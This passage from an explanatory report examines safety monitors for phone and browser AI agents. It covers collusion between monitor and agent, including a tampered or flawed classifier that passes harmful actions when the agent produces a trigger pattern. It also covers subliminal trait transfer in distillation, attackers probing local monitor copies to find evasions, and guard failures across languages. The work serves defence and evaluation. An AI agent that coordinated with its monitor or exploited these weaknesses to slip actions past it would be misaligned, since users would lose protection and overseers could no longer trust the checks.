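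There is some evidence that models favor others of their own family. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) measured whether five models acted with apparent consideration for other models, for example by supporting one that expressed distress. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more consideration for models of their own family. This is a reason to test same-family monitors for leniency, although showing consideration for a model is different from approving its harmful actions.

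A monitor on a phone usually has much less reason to protect the agent. It doesn't need the agent's name, a record of their shared history or information about what happens to the agent after a block. If its input contains only the request, the screen and the proposed action, it has little basis for favoring the agent. Developers could maintain this by keeping anything about the agent's fate out of the input.

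### Could a classifier that outputs one score collude?

Prompt Guard 2 reads a passage and returns a score. It keeps no memory between checks, pursues no goal over time and can't write to the agent. Planned collusion, in which the monitor hides its intentions during testing, is very hard to imagine in a model this limited.

A classifier and an agent can produce the same effect as collusion without any plan. The classifier could learn to give a low risk score whenever its input contains a certain pattern, either because of a flaw in the training data or because someone tampered with the model. If the agent produced that pattern, whether by accident or because someone had trained it to, the classifier would pass harmful actions that it normally blocks. Calling the accidental case collusion would be misleading, but the user would still lose the protection.

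MobileGrail has more ways to communicate, through its running record and the corrections it sends the agent. Chrome's critic also sends feedback. A capable monitor could use these messages to coordinate with the agent. A developer worried about collusion could limit the feedback to a few fixed reasons. Claude Code already does this in most sessions, returning only the name of the broken rule.

### What a monitor can learn from its teacher

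A small monitor distilled from a larger model may also pick up that model's unintended tendencies. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a preference, such as a love of owls, and had it generate lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything besides numbers and trained a second model on the rest. The second model often came to prefer owls too, although its training data never mentioned them.

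*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that the original study found subliminal learning only when teacher and student started from the same base model. The explanation is roughly that two models with the same starting weights store traits in matching ways. A training step that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also moves its weights towards the teacher's, so the student picks up other traits of the teacher too.

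Tang and colleagues found that preferences can transfer from teacher to student without a shared base model, but much more weakly. They trained small student models on numbers from teachers with an added preference, and compared them with students of teachers without one. They counted a run as a clear transfer if the student's preference was stronger than that of every comparison student.

| Teacher and student | Runs with a clear transfer | Median increase in those runs |
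|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia models with different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models for the three animals it tested.

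The training method matters as well. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. They concluded that it depended on LoRA, a method that saves computing resources by training only a small set of added weights. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute that explanation in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. They found that the effect grew with the amount of data, and that training all the weights could also produce it, but with far more examples. With about 25,800 examples from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest LoRA add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained.

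All of this suggests a low risk for MobileGrail. Zhang and colleagues trained all the weights of a Qwen model on a fairly small dataset, 21,605 steps of output from Gemini, which belongs to a different model family. The risk would be higher if a company built its agent and monitor from the same base model and trained the monitor on the agent's output.

MobileGrail can still learn from Gemini in an ordinary way, because the training text consists of Gemini's judgments about safety. If Gemini tends to overlook a certain kind of violation, the examples may teach the guard to overlook it too. Checking Gemini's answers against the labels reduces this risk but can't help with dangers missing from the training tasks. The subliminal learning experiments above transferred simple preferences and didn't test whether a guard would learn to favour its teacher's actions.

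### How independent the named systems are

A monitor can differ from the agent in its weights and training, in its supplier, and in what it reads.

| Monitor | Different weights and training? | Different supplier? | Shielded from what the agent reads? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's critic | Not stated; both use Gemini | No | Mostly; it receives metadata about the action |
| Claude Code's classifier | Possibly not; both are Claude models | No | Mostly; it receives no tool results |
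| MobileGrail with the Qwen agent it was tested on | Yes | No | No |
| MobileGrail with a Gemini agent | Yes, but Gemini taught it | Yes | No |

The monitors in Chrome and Claude Code look the least independent because they share a supplier with the agents they check, but these systems may be better protected than MobileGrail against planted instructions. They are more exposed to errors that arise when the supplier's models lack relevant information or misclassify a danger. For example, if Gemini doesn't recognise that a button starts a subscription, Chrome's planner may click it and the critic may approve.

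None of the three systems has a published figure for how often monitor and agent miss the same cases. To measure this, a developer would run the agent without a monitor, collect the dangerous actions it takes and calculate the share the monitor would have allowed, which is the miss rate that matters most. Strong agents make few such mistakes, so the developer would need to run many tasks.

### Evasion and the user's language

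In evasion, an agent or an outsider gets a harmful action past a monitor that isn't colluding with them. This can happen even if the monitor and agent share no flaws. Local monitors are at a disadvantage because attackers can study their own copy for as long as they like, and any weakness they find remains on each device until that device installs an update. The operator of a cloud monitor can change the model for everyone at once.

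A guard can also fail for reasons unrelated to an attacker, such as the user's language. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) tested 19 guards on the 1,220 recorded steps that Zheng and colleagues had used for StepGuard. They translated the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic and left everything else, including the actions, unchanged. They ran the guards in the cloud, but several were small enough to run on a laptop.

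Every significant drop in recall, the share of unsafe steps caught, was in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Nemotron Nano 9B's recall fell by 3.1 percentage points when the request was in German and by 7.4 points when it was in Amharic. Some guards with 12 to 30 billion parameters blocked harmless steps more often, by up to 5 points, while the large commercial models changed by about a point at most. The guards built specifically to check agents changed their verdicts more often than the general models did.

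Some effects were much larger than the average. Translating one request into Turkish raised the share of steps that TS-Guard blocked from 12% to 92%. Most of the extra verdict changes were on steps where the agent's reasoning repeated the original English request, so the guards may have been reacting to the mismatch between the two languages. A guard that never sees the agent's reasoning might be less affected, but on a phone the request and the app can also be in different languages.

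Gemini 3.8 Flash, MobileGrail's teacher, gave the same verdicts in every language and when it received no request, so its consistency doesn't show that it understood the translated requests. It may have recognised the attacks from the rest of the material. That wouldn't be enough to judge whether a payment goes to the right person, because only the request identifies whom the user wants to pay.

### Reducing shared failures

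Regular updates shorten the time in which a known weakness can be exploited. They take effect more slowly on devices than on a server, and each new version needs testing against old failures and in every language the product supports.

Developers can also use several different monitors, but these help less than the same number of independent monitors would. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which nine leading models acting as judges provided only about as much independent information as two. Similarly, Kim and colleagues simulated hiring in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms ranking applicants independently, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

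Each extra model on a phone also uses memory and adds delay, and if any one of them can block an action, their false blocks add up. Giving the existing monitor a second source of information, such as the address book, would often use fewer resources. A fixed rule, such as a $30 payment limit, uses even fewer, and it holds even if a false message misleads both the agent and the monitor.

Many systems escalate a case to the user or a stronger model when the monitor disagrees with the agent or is unsure, but a shared error may produce neither signal. Gorbett and colleagues tried to detect such errors among claims that two models both accepted. A score based on the probes' confidence ranked a shared error above a correct agreement about 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A detector trained on labelled examples reached 82% on familiar kinds of data but fell to 64–66% on unfamiliar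 kinds.

They also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Each model judges a claim and its opposite separately, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. A similar test might work for a guard, which could judge separately whether a payment matches the request and whether it conflicts with the request. A phone could count the contradictions without uploading any screens. But the test misses the shared error if both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

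It is therefore safer to base escalation partly on how serious the action is. A phone could ask the user to confirm any payment to a new recipient, even when the agent and the monitor are both confident. The confirmation should show where the recipient's number came from, because a user who sees only "Daniel, $30" cannot tell that the number came from a suspicious message.
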